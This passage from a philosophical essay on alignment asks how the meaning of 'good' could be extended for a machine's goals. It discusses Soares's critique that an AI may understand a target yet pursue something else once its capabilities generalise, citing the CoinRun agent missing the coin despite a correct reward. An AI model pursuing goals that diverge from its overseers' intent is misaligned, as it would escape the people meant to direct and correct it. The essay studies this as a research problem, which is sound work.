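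We have less choice in how we extend the concept of happiness. We could decide to use the word for whatever makes people answer "I am happy" in surveys, but a machine that got miserable people to give that answer would have missed something that mattered all along. The three examples suggest that extending a concept is more like a choice when the old concept was a collection of social practices than when it was an attempt to track something that matters to people independently of the word.

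Jackson and Pettit's decision about atoms was also a choice in this sense. They describe it as a sensible decision about meaning, and they would make similar adjustments to moral words if necessary. But not much depended on the decision about "atom", since physicists would have built the same reactors if they had announced that atoms don't exist and invented another word. If a machine's goal contains the word "good", however, deciding what the word means is also deciding what the machine will do.

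We can choose between extensions of "honour" or "gender" by asking which choice would be better, but for "good", that question uses the word whose extension is in doubt. A machine that used candidate A to answer it would probably recommend A, because using A as the standard tends to promote well-being, and a machine that used B might recommend B for a similar reason. The choice needs some other basis, such as the part of morality that A and B share, or a procedure that people who disagree about goodness can accept as fair.

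### Finding the referent and pursuing it

Even a perfect answer about what "good" refers to wouldn't make a machine pursue it. This point is central to *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), a critical review of alignment research by Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time. Soares discusses Armstrong's concept extrapolation among other plans. His general complaint is that the field largely neglects one hard problem. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work well in many new areas, but that whatever kept its goals in line with human wishes during training will not carry over in the same way.

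Soares compares AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people acquired desires that only roughly matched this, and when they became clever enough they invented birth control. He expects the same of an AI that learns to build diamond-like things in training. It might understand what diamonds are and still pursue something else.

Soares is more sympathetic to Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, because it aims to identify an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in the AI's ontology. But he calls this only "step one" towards directing the AI's motivations at one of those concepts. By that standard, concept extrapolation is a first step at most, since it too is mainly about identifying the right concept. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares describes working out how to aim an artificial general intelligence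 at anything as harder than working out where to aim it.

The CoinRun experiment shows on a small scale that these tasks are separate. The agent often missed the coin even after a person had picked the correct reward function. Some of these misses may have been due to a lack of skill, but choosing the right function didn't guarantee the right behaviour.

A defender of concept extrapolation could reply that an AI whose abilities suddenly improve is in a new situation. Its old goal has to extend to actions and ideas that are new to it, which is the kind of change Armstrong wants agents to detect and handle carefully. This reply is reasonable if the agent already cares about extending its goal correctly. But Soares worries about how the agent would come to care, and a better method of extrapolation doesn't address that.

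Another reply is that the target may not need to be so exact. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that powerful AIs would act catastrophically because of strange motivations acquired in training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes this concern seriously but is less pessimistic, especially about AIs with intermediate abilities. It argues that we don't have to build AIs whose long-term goals we would be happy to see them optimize extremely hard. An AI that isn't trying to maximize goodness could probably manage with a rougher idea of what "good" refers to, though it would still have to act on that idea.

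The third platitude matters to this dispute because if goodness motivated whoever recognized it, an AI that found the referent of "good" would automatically have some motivation to pursue it. Smith, discussing Foot, distinguishes recognizing a norm from embracing it. Someone can know how etiquette requires him to answer a letter and have no desire to answer it that way. Candidate B satisfies the third platitude for people because it consists of what people would want to want. A machine with different desires could identify B correctly in every case without being motivated to pursue it.
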